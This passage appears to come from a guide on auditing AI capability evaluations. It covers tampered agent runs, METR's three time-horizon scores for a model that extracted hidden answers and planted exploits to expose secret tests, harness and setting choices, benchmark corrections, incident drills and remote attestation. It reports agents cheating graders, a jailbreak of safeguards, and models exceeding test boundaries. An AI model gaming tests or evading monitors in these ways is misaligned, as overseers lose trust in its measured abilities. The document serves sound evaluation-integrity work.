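Once a check has found something, the organiser has to work out whether it affected the result. The audit tool in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) does this for AI agents by examining whether the agent had access to something it should not have had, whether it used that access in the run, and whether doing so changed the score. An AI model makes the judgement, and a separate step checks it against the log, the submitted work and the grader's output.

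One of the runs that Mohl and colleagues reviewed meets all three conditions. The agent was supposed to run three programs and report the labels on the final plot, but it found the labels in the plotting program without running any of the programs. In another run, an agent broke into a system with a secret key that it apparently remembered from its training data, and the human reviewer wasn't sure whether this was a violation or fair use of public knowledge.

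It is usually impossible to establish the second condition for human participants, because a guard who has heard the plan leaves no record of how he used it. At Y-12, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General rejected the results without establishing that condition, after a Sandia National Laboratories expert on the simulation program said that viewing the simulations beforehand gave away too much. When an agent has a complete log, the organiser can be less strict and keep a run in which the agent never used its access.

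The organiser then has four options.

| Decision | When to choose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Void the exercise | The alteration may have affected every run, or nobody can tell which ones | A supervisor saw all the scenarios the day before |
| Drop a finding | Only some conclusions depend on the altered part | Guards learned the start time, so the test can't show how they respond to surprise, but it can still show that a radio channel failed |
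| Report a range | The organiser knows which runs were altered but not how they would have ended otherwise | An agent edited the grader in 8 of 40 runs |
| Rerun | The organiser can remove the cause, and the range is too wide for the decision at hand | A shared folder exposed the answers, and the threshold lies inside the range |

Deciding which findings to drop requires a list of the claims that depend on each part of the environment. Van Riper's ratings of the constraints in Millennium Challenge are a good model.

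The NRC classifies a mock attack as "indeterminate" if an anomaly skewed the result so badly that the inspectors cannot determine the outcome. This can happen, for example, when there is a serious failure in controlling the exercise, or when guards win using tactics that the site's plan did not anticipate or that conflicted with their training. Such a win doesn't show that the approved plan works, even if the guards improvised well.

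The NRC classed one of 35 exercises as indeterminate in 2023, four of 38 in 2024 (*Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2024), and none of 33 in 2025. The details are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the five indeterminate exercises involved tampering or a leak. The category still improves the published figures, because the regulator doesn't have to count a spoiled exercise as a win or a loss.

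An organiser could abuse such a category by voiding the losses and keeping the wins. To prevent this, the baseline should include the rules for voiding a run, and the person who applies them shouldn't know the score. The organiser should also publish the number of voided exercises next to the results, as the NRC does.

### Forty runs and three success rates

Suppose an agent succeeds in 26 of 40 runs, and reviewers find that it altered the environment in 8 of the 26. The numbers are invented. The published rate depends on how the organiser treats those eight runs:

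| Treatment of the 8 altered runs | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 18 of 40 | 45% |
| Discard them | 18 of 32 | 56% |
| Accept them as successes | 26 of 40 | 65% |

Discarding the runs in which the agent tampered can make the success rate misleading because it changes the mix of tasks. Suppose 20 tasks are easy and 20 are hard. The agent honestly solves 16 of the easy tasks and 2 of the hard ones, gets stuck on the other 18 hard ones, and tampers in 8 of those. Its honest success rate is 18 out of 40, or 45%. Discarding the 8 runs leaves 20 easy tasks and 12 hard ones, so the rate rises to 18 out of 32, or 56%, because the remaining tasks are easier on average.

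Counting altered runs as failures can also mislead. An agent may take a shortcut because it is quicker, on a task it could have solved properly. If it could have solved the task properly in all eight altered runs, its success rate without shortcuts would be 65%. Without more evidence, the organiser knows only that this rate lies between 45% and 65%. Reporting the easy and hard tasks separately is more informative here, giving 80% on the easy tasks and between 10% and 50% on the hard ones.

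The range widens if the reviewers missed some alterations. If they catch 70% of alterations, finding 8 suggests there were 11 or 12. Three or four of the 18 apparently honest successes may then be altered too, which would reduce the lower end of the range to between 35% and 38%. Chance adds roughly 15 percentage points in each direction because there are only 40 runs.

Whether the organiser needs to rerun the test depends on the decision the result will inform. If a developer has promised extra safeguards for any agent that succeeds more than 80% of the time, even the top of the range is too low to trigger them. If the threshold is 50%, the range includes it, so the developer should repair the environment and rerun the test.

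The cautious figure also depends on the claim. A customer who wants to rely on the agent should plan for 45%. Someone worried that the agent could carry out a cyberattack should plan for 65%, because it may have been able to succeed in the eight altered runs.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding affected runs when violations are rare and marking them as failures when they are common. This is reasonable, because the choice hardly matters when violations are rare. If 0.1% of runs are altered successes, the success rate differs by at most a tenth of a percentage point whether those runs are counted as successes, discarded, or counted as failures. CAISI also recommends publishing transcripts, which lets other people redo the calculation. Public logs let SWE-bench users check how much copying from the code's version history had affected earlier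 scores.

### METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the same choice made a real measurement almost meaningless. METR (2026) was estimating GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the OpenAI model completes half the time. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests.

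| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, whereas the success rates in the 40-run example differed by less than half. A time horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks because METR has to estimate the task length at which success falls to 50%. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, which explains why the interval is so wide. Its upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

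METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of the model's abilities. The highest is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Choosing the 11.3-hour figure because it follows the standard rule would not solve the problem, since the model might still have completed some of those tasks without cheating. A rerun with clearer instructions could help, because METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

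METR still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer. The conclusion can therefore stand without a usable time horizon, but it is only as strong as that evidence.

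## Running an AI evaluation with the developer's own staff

METR relied partly on OpenAI's own scores when it judged GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer's staff can change their own model's score without tampering with anything, because they choose the test settings. A choice that looks routine can change the score a lot, sometimes without anybody noticing.

### What staff can change

| Setting | Changes that raise the score | Changes that lower it |
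|---|---|---|
| Model version | Testing a stronger internal version than customers get | Testing an early version, before training has finished |
| System prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the task) | Adding hints or a method | Leaving out facts that a real user would supply |
| Safeguards | Switching off the filters that block dangerous requests | Leaving them on, so that the model refuses |
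| Tools and harness | Web search, a code interpreter, better memory | A bare interface |
| Time and token budget | A limit the model never reaches | A limit that stops it halfway |
| Number of attempts | Counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts works | Counting only the first attempt |
| Task selection | Dropping tasks the model fails | Dropping tasks it solves, or keeping impossible ones |
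| Grader | Accepting incomplete work | Rejecting correct work in an unexpected form |
| Rules for excluding runs | Discarding failures as technical faults | Counting crashed runs as failures |

Staff usually know which result their company would like. A developer wants a high score on a test of a skill it advertises. If it has promised extra safeguards or a delayed release for any model above a danger threshold, a low score on that test saves it money. The same staff may therefore be tempted to give a model a large token budget for the first test and a small one for the second. A company that hopes to sell its model to security firms, however, may want a high score on a hacking test, so the organiser should write down which result the company wants on each test.

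A test for dangerous capabilities should use settings at least as generous as those behind the company's best published capability score. This rule removes much of the temptation to test the model under weaker settings. If that score came from ten attempts with web search, the test should allow the same.

Evaluators need to decide separately whether to run the test with the model's safety filters on. A test with the filters on measures the product that customers use, while a test with them off measures what the model could do for someone who got around the filters or stole the model. Both results are useful, but a low score with the filters on doesn't show that the model lacks the skill.

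### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for OpenAI's model from the same day in September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long conversations (compaction).

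The model was also allowed different amounts of reasoning for the two headline figures, "max" for the 62.7% and "high" for the 99.9%. The full results allow a fairer comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
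| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Reasoning effort hardly affects the score with the adapter but affects it greatly with the standard harness, where no reasoning beat low effort. A tester who happened to choose the standard harness and low effort would have reported 17.5% for a model that can score nearly 100%. If the games had tested a dangerous skill, that tester would have missed the danger.

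OpenAI had argued for the adapter's settings a few weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Staff describe being puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. They found that the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, and also discarded the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When they retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

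OpenAI wants testers to use these settings because its products use them. ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games with it. Both positions are reasonable, because the standard harness suits comparisons between companies and OpenAI's settings suit predictions of what a customer will get. For a danger test, OpenAI's argument is stronger, since a person who wants to misuse a model will pick whatever harness works best. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

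The labels are easy to lose. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread after Astra's launch set its 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. When both used the same harness, the gain was 55 points instead of 92. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the mismatched comparison.

OpenAI's discovery also shows how honest staff can bias a set of results. They examined the harness because the score disappointed them, and they would have had less reason to look if a fault had raised it. When staff investigate only disappointing capability scores, or only alarming danger scores, the results will shift in the direction the company wants even if every correction is right. The remedy is to run the same checks on every result, including the welcome ones.

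### Attempts, tasks and failed runs

Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The records for Tier 4, its hardest level, show how much the less obvious settings can matter.

An example is the number of attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one through a web app and one through Epoch's own harness. Each solved 6 of 48 problems, or 13%, but they weren't all the same problems. Counting a problem as solved if either run solved it gives 8 of 48, or 17%. If every problem had been equally hard, two attempts should have produced

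1 − (1 − 6/48)² = 23%

The real gain was smaller because a model tends to solve some problems nearly every time and others never. An organiser therefore can't calculate the effect of extra attempts from one run's success rate, and has to record each attempt separately.

Task selection can have a larger effect. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of those 48 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems, 55% of the 20 that Epoch withholds, and 38% overall. This difference is the opposite of what one would expect if access had helped, and Epoch found it was not statistically significant. But someone who could choose the subset after seeing the results could have reported any of the three scores.

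Rules for failed runs matter most when connections are unreliable. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on FrontierMath Tier 4, 8 of the 48 runs hit network errors or timeouts, and the harness generally marked such runs wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports a score of 2%, or one problem solved. Excluding the eight runs would have raised the score only to 2.5%, but rerunning them might have made a large difference, since the model would have scored 19% if it had solved all eight.

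Web access can raise scores considerably when the answers are online. Cursor, which makes coding software, examined runs on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks taken from real projects. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports that Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor sealed the projects' edit histories and restricted internet access. This account is second-hand, and Cursor sells a competing model, though that model's score reportedly fell by a similar amount.

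When several settings differ at once, it is hard to tell which one mattered. OpenAI's FrontierMath results for its o3 and o3-mini models differed from Epoch AI's. Epoch AI says the difference may be due to a more powerful harness, more computing time, or a different set of problems. An update to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had scored its best internal version while Epoch tested the public one. That is a guess, which a complete record of the settings would have made unnecessary.

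### Corrections change the score too

Staff who find a genuine mistake ought to fix it, but the fix is still a change to the test environment. METR's correction of March 2026 altered published results without a single new run. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time t, and σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half at zero. The chance is therefore 50% when t equals h, so h is the time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's program was meant to pick the h and β that best fitted the results, but it also penalised large values of β, which made the curves too flat. A strong model succeeds at most of the available tasks, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task time. Removing the penalty reduced recent models'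 time horizons by up to 20%.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculates time horizons under other defensible assumptions. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few public research tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. More surprisingly, counting every task under 15 minutes as solved cut the horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the better record made the curve steeper and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Most of these alternatives stay within METR's very wide confidence interval, but an analyst who tried several and reported the most convenient could still move the result by hours.

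FrontierMath's correction was larger. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350 (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). Scores rose but rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch's posts as collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Stable rankings are reassuring to a customer choosing between models, but a danger threshold is a fixed level, so a correction can push an unchanged model over it even if the rankings hold.

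In a 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, OpenAI's staff selected the 138 that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had serious flaws, such as tests that required a function name not given in the task. Those 82 are 16% of the full set, so a model that solved every solvable problem might score only about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%.

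The audit also found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some official solutions, which had evidently leaked into their training data. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Because the staff had examined only problems that a model often failed, they were likely to find tests that reject correct solutions and miss tests that accept incorrect ones.

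The second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, screened all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. A review led by AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate review by engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The best model had already passed 80.3% of the tasks, so the broken tasks can't all reject correct work. The engineers found many whose tests were too lax.

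Choosing which benchmarks to report is also a kind of task selection. A developer might audit a test only when its models stop improving on it, and OpenAI's first audit followed a slowdown in scores. Still, the evidence OpenAI published is detailed enough to make its decision look sound. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had made a similar decision earlier, dropping SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

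### Version numbers and old results

A corrected test needs a new version number, and nobody should compare scores from different versions as if they came from the same test. Staff may be able to rescore old results, depending on what was wrong with the test and what records they kept.

| What was wrong | How to rescore old results | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis | Recalculate from the stored successes and failures | METR's curves, March 2026 |
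| The grader | Grade the stored answers again | One FrontierMath problem, January 2026 |
| The task | Run the models again on the corrected task | Another FrontierMath problem, January 2026 |
| The budget | Run the models again on everything | FrontierMath's tenfold increase in tokens, November 2025 |

The last two repairs cost money, so testers limit them. After correcting the faulty task, Epoch AI reran only models that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. After raising the token budget, it reran a selection of recent, high-performing models. This is a sensible way to save money, but a chart that mixed the two budgets would exaggerate progress, because the older models would have been tested with the smaller one. Readers can use the version number to notice when scores come from different budgets.

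A new version can also make a test more precise. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. For Claude Opus 4.5, the extra tasks lowered the top of the confidence interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. METR still publishes the old series separately.

A developer can follow the same practice internally. When staff correct a danger test, they should also rescore the previous model and report the old and new scores together, with the reason for the change.

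### When the model rates the work

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its Claude models carry out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is level 4 on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully autonomous), and means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction.

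IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic measured AI involvement in its internal AI research and development. Staff sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then researched how people did each kind of task and how much AI was involved. A separate Claude model assigned the levels of AI involvement.

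Claude both gathered and graded the evidence about itself. A separate grader prevents one model from approving its own conclusion, but two versions of Claude may share the same habits of judgement. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had a similar problem with the AI that read transcripts for them.

The headline figure is also sensitive to small changes in the grader's leniency. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, so at least 64% was at level 3, just below the cutoff. If a slightly more generous grader moved a tenth of that work up a level, the index would rise from 26% to about 32%. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the level, provided that the same grader rated both months with the same instructions. If Anthropic used a newer grader in August, that change could account for some of the rise.

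It isn't clear whether Anthropic would prefer a high or a low figure. A high figure advertises Claude and supports the chief executive's call for slower development, while a low one would reassure people who worry about losing control. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

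People could check this inexpensively by rating a random 200 tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. If they rated accurately, which they may not, this would estimate the share to within about 6 percentage points. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey about model use provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing and detail of its questions, and the general difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. A model from another company could serve as a third rater, and a large disagreement among the three would at least show that the 26% depends on who is grading.

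### Why developers still need to test their own models

Staff have access that outsiders usually lack. They can test a model version that the company will never release, switch off its safeguards and read its private reasoning. ARC Prize, for example, can't see the reasoning that its own harness passes along, even with the Provider Adapter.

A developer's own staff can also run an evaluation sooner than outside evaluators. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation of about 1,000 runs that would in theory take a day. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to review suspected cheating. METR also has too few staff to test every model. A developer that needs to know whether to continue a training run may not be able to wait.

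The developer's staff know the system, which helps them find faults, as when OpenAI recognised that a harness was discarding its model's reasoning. They are also the most likely to know which settings bring out a dangerous skill.

The last advantage is secrecy. A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack may contain working attack methods, and each outside recipient could leak them. The test questions also need protection. SWE-bench Verified lost much of its value after its published answers got into training data.

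These are good reasons for the developer's own staff to make the first measurement. But outsiders also need a reason to believe the result, so outside evaluators need a way to check it.

### An internal procedure

1. Staff fix every setting before they see a result. They adjust the harness on a small set of practice tasks, freeze it, and then use different tasks for the real test, as METR does.
2. The model, the tasks and the grader have different owners, who can't edit one another's files. At least one of them reports to a manager who isn't responsible for the launch.
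3. Two people approve any later change, and they write down the reason before they know what it does to the score.
4. The graders don't know which model they are scoring. Runs from an older model go into the same batch under code names.
5. The company keeps every run, including crashes and abandoned trials, and numbers each one when it starts.
6. A second team repeats the test from the written settings.

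The fourth step is imperfect because an experienced grader may recognise a model's style. OpenAI took a related precaution for graders who get help from AI in the SWE-bench Pro audit, where it had its engineers form their own view of each task before they could read the AI system's analysis.

The fifth step stops staff from repeating a test until they like the result. In its test on unsolved problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős, Epoch AI gives each model one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and lists solutions from those official runs separately from other solutions.

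As an example of the sixth, the Center for AI Safety first reproduced OpenAI's reported GPT-5.4 results on SWE-bench Pro to validate its own set-up (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). It also published details of its hardware, which can affect coding scores. The matching results were good evidence that both teams ran the test in much the same way, but they couldn't reveal the broken tasks.

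### A dangerous-capability test, step by step

Suppose a developer has promised to restrict access to any model that can take over at least 20% of a set of simulated company networks. The numbers here are invented. The settings file specifies the exact model version, turns off the safeguards, and uses the harness and token budget that produced the developer's best published coding score. The model gets five attempts at each of 50 networks, and a network counts as taken over if any attempt succeeds, so taking over ten networks would reach the threshold.

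Staff adjust the harness on ten practice networks, then freeze it. In the full test, the model takes over 8 of the 50 networks, or 16%. The logs show that in six of the other 42 networks, a login server had crashed before the model reached it.

An engineer proposes leaving out the six networks with technical faults, which would give 8 of 44, or 18%, still below the threshold. But the settings file requires staff to repair and rerun any such network. The owner of the tasks and a colleague who hasn't seen the scores approve the repair, and the model succeeds on three of the six. The total is now 11 of 50, or 22%.

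The same rule has to apply to faults that helped the model. Staff check the eight networks it took the first time and find one whose firewall never started. The model fails on the rerun with a working firewall. That leaves 10 of 50, or exactly 20%, so the developer has to restrict access. If staff looked only for faults that hurt the model, they would report 22%, and if they looked only for faults that helped it, 14%.

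Next, the graders score the doubtful runs, such as one in which the model got an administrator's password but never used it. They don't know whether a run came from the new model or the old one. Staff also rerun the old model on the seven repaired networks, so the company can still compare the two models. The second team then builds the test from the settings file and gets 12 of 50. The difference of two networks could easily be chance, and both results lead to the same decision.

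If the networks are a random sample of the kind the developer cares about, even the original score of 8 out of 50 could occur by chance with a true rate as high as about 28%. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 20%, the developer would need a score of 4 or fewer. The settings file should specify which standard applies, because a developer that has just scored 8 will be strongly tempted to choose the looser one.

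This procedure stops a single engineer from skewing a result. It does much less to stop a chief executive, since all the owners work for the same company and may hold its shares. Sending the settings file's hash and the list of runs to an outsider before the test makes it harder to rewrite either later. The developer could also use outside testers for every third test, as European rules require banks to do.

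### Incident drills inside an AI company

An AI company can also stage an emergency to test its own response. The control team might have an agent copy files out of a training system, or pretend somebody has stolen a password, and then time how long the staff take to notice and stop the breach.

Unlike the guards at Y-12, a security engineer at an AI company may have administrator rights over the staged system, the monitor that should raise the alarm, and the log that records the time of the alarm. An engineer who hears about the drill could make an alert more sensitive the day before, look for the account the control team will use, or change a time in the log afterwards.

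The control team can't take these rights away, because the responders need them to stop a real attack. It can copy each log entry, as it is written, to a system that the security department doesn't control, and keep its own record of when each staged event began. It can also make an unannounced copy of the alert rules some weeks before the exercise and compare it with the rules in force on the day. Like the snapshot at Y-12, this works best if nobody can guess when the copy will be made.

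The score should cover what people decide as well as what the monitor detects. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff received an alert and let the run continue. A drill that ended at the alert would have missed that decision and counted the detection as a success.

Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most serious go to people. A control team could test the later steps by planting ten transcripts of staged misconduct and counting how many reach a person. It would have to freeze the ranking software first, so that nobody could push the planted cases up the list. It should also spread them over several weeks, because ten in one week could take up a fifth of the cases that people see.

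AI agents can leak a drill plan too. Anthropic's index drew on Slack messages and internal documents, so agents at such a company may well be able to read a plan left in a shared folder. If the same model helps run the monitor, the company has in effect warned one of the defenders. The plan is safer on paper or in a system the agents can't search.

Finally, the control team needs a way to tell responders immediately which events are staged, in case a real attack begins during the drill. Only a few people should be able to confirm this, and they have to be reachable at any hour. Otherwise, an engineer who suspects a drill may ignore a real alarm.

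## Checking a developer's internal evaluation from outside

Regulators, auditors and customers usually learn about a developer's evaluation from a system card, the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks. They didn't see the test, and the company chose what to tell them. In its response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI wrote that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". Outsiders can learn much more by asking for specific records.

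### What to ask for

| Question | Record that would answer it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What did somebody approve before the first run? | The settings file and the rules for excluding runs, with a hash that an outsider already holds | The approval is dated after the first result |
| What changed afterwards? | The change record, with reasons and approvers | Every change moves the score in the direction the company wants |
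| Who could edit the grader? | A list of accounts with permission to write to it, and a log of edits | The list includes the tested agent, or a manager responsible for the launch |
| Which runs did staff exclude? | A numbered list of every run that started | Numbers are missing, or the reasons came after the scores |
| Is the tested model the released one? | Hashes of both sets of weights (the numbers a model learned in training), and the instructions and filters used with each | The report describes the tested model only as an early or nearly finished version |

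The number of excluded runs can matter more than the score. Suppose a system card reports that a model took over the simulated network in 9 of 60 runs, or 15%, and the developer has promised extra safeguards at 20%. If the run list shows 75 runs, staff left out 15. The rate over all 75 would be 12% if the model failed in those 15 and 32% if it succeeded. The reader can't tell whether the model is below the threshold until the developer accounts for the excluded runs.

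It is often hard to tell whether the tested model behaves like the final one. *Scheming research*, a list of assessments by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes testing a "near-final checkpoint" of GPT-5.3-Codex that was said to be representative of the model. That may well be true, but a few more days of training can change how a model behaves, and outsiders have no way of checking.

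Even if outside evaluators test the same model weights that a company deploys, their results may not apply to the deployed system, because the company can change the filters around the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AISI found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. AISI could not verify the final configuration, so its published finding is about safeguards that OpenAI says it has since replaced.

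### Four ways of checking

An outsider can read the developer's report, review its logs and transcripts, rerun the test, or have an evaluator present throughout. The table compares what each method is likely to detect.

| Problem | Reading the report | Reviewing logs and transcripts | Rerunning the test | Being present throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody edited the grader | Only if the developer discloses it | Yes, if the logs cover the grader | Perhaps, if the scores differ | Yes, if the evaluator can see who has access |
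| Staff left out failed runs | Only if the report gives the total | Yes, if the run list is complete | Perhaps | Yes |
| The agent copied the answers | Rarely | Often | Not if it copies them again | Often |
| The tested model isn't the released one | Rarely | Yes, if the logs contain hashes | Yes, if the outsider tests the released model | Yes, if the evaluator stays until the release |
| Some tasks are impossible | Sometimes | Often | No, if both tests use the same tasks | Often |
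| The test measures the wrong thing | Often | Often | No | Often |

Reading the developer's report takes the least effort of any method. It catches poor test design better than one might expect, since a careful reader can notice that a test doesn't support the claim. But it can't reveal a change to the test environment that the developer doesn't know about or would rather not mention.

Rerunning a test is the only method that doesn't depend on the developer's account of the original run, but its results are harder to interpret when the test involves agents. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), points out that moving from a single model to a system and then to several agents adds sources of variance.

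An outside evaluator's test environment can also fail. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models' activity went beyond the tests' intended boundaries. Outsiders who rerun a test should therefore publish the same records they ask the developer for.

An evaluator who is present during the evaluation can ask people about their decisions before they forget the reasons. How useful this is depends on how long the evaluator can stay. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face at first had only two days at OpenAI, and reached six because OpenAI invited them back twice. They also arrived after the event, so their visit amounted to reviewing logs on site.

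### What METR saw of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much an outsider can check using documents. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For a pilot review, METR (2025) received three kinds of unpublished evidence: existing internal materials, written answers, and interviews with key employees. The materials included the complete report and a draft critique by an Anthropic team whose job is to find flaws in such arguments.

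In February 2026 Anthropic published a report with a section on the danger of AI automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists evidence from its original review, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on unpublished evidence, so readers know which ones they must take on trust.

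METR reviewed Anthropic's argument rather than building its own. Anthropic wrote all the listed items, and none is a test log or a copy of a grader. They could help METR find a weak inference, such as the one Anthropic drew from a staff survey, but they could not help it detect an edited scoring program.

Readers also need to check which text the reviewers saw. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, one from 11 February and one from 3 March. METR expected the public report to match the later version in content but not necessarily in wording. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the March version generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places.

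An outside review of a risk report isn't automatic, but Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, may ask for one. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report.

### Remote attestation, step by step

A developer may not want to give its model to an auditor, and an auditor may not want to show the developer its questions, because the developer could train on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep both the model and the questions secret during an audit. The audit runs in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what happens inside. Remote attestation then confirms which software the enclave is running.

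1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a public key, which anyone can use to send it secrets, and a private key that never leaves it.
3. The chip takes a hash of the loaded software and signs it together with the public key.
4. The developer and the auditor compare the hash with the approved image, and check the signature with the hardware maker.
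5. The developer sends its encrypted model, and the auditor sends its encrypted program and questions.
6. The enclave hashes all three, runs the test and produces a single overall score.
7. The chip signs a statement that links the hashes to the score, and the statement goes into a public log.

A second enclave can later run the model for customers and sign each answer, so customers can confirm that they are using the tested model. This check would also catch honest mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version.

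Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and tried it with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) cost $5.80 in the enclave. That was 2.2 times the $2.61 it cost on the same number of ordinary processor cores, and about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times for the GPU, but that number compares the GPU with the ordinary processor.

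The prototype was also slow, at 1.84 tokens a second compared with 202 on the GPU. An evaluation with 1,000 agent runs of a million tokens each would cost about $58,000 and take one enclave 17 years. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on suitable GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold, but they haven't measured this.

The model also had to be compressed to fit in the enclave. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. Part of the gap came from answers that the test program couldn't read. The protocol can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but an auditor still has to decide whether its score is a fair substitute for the original's.

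### Proofs that need no trusted chip

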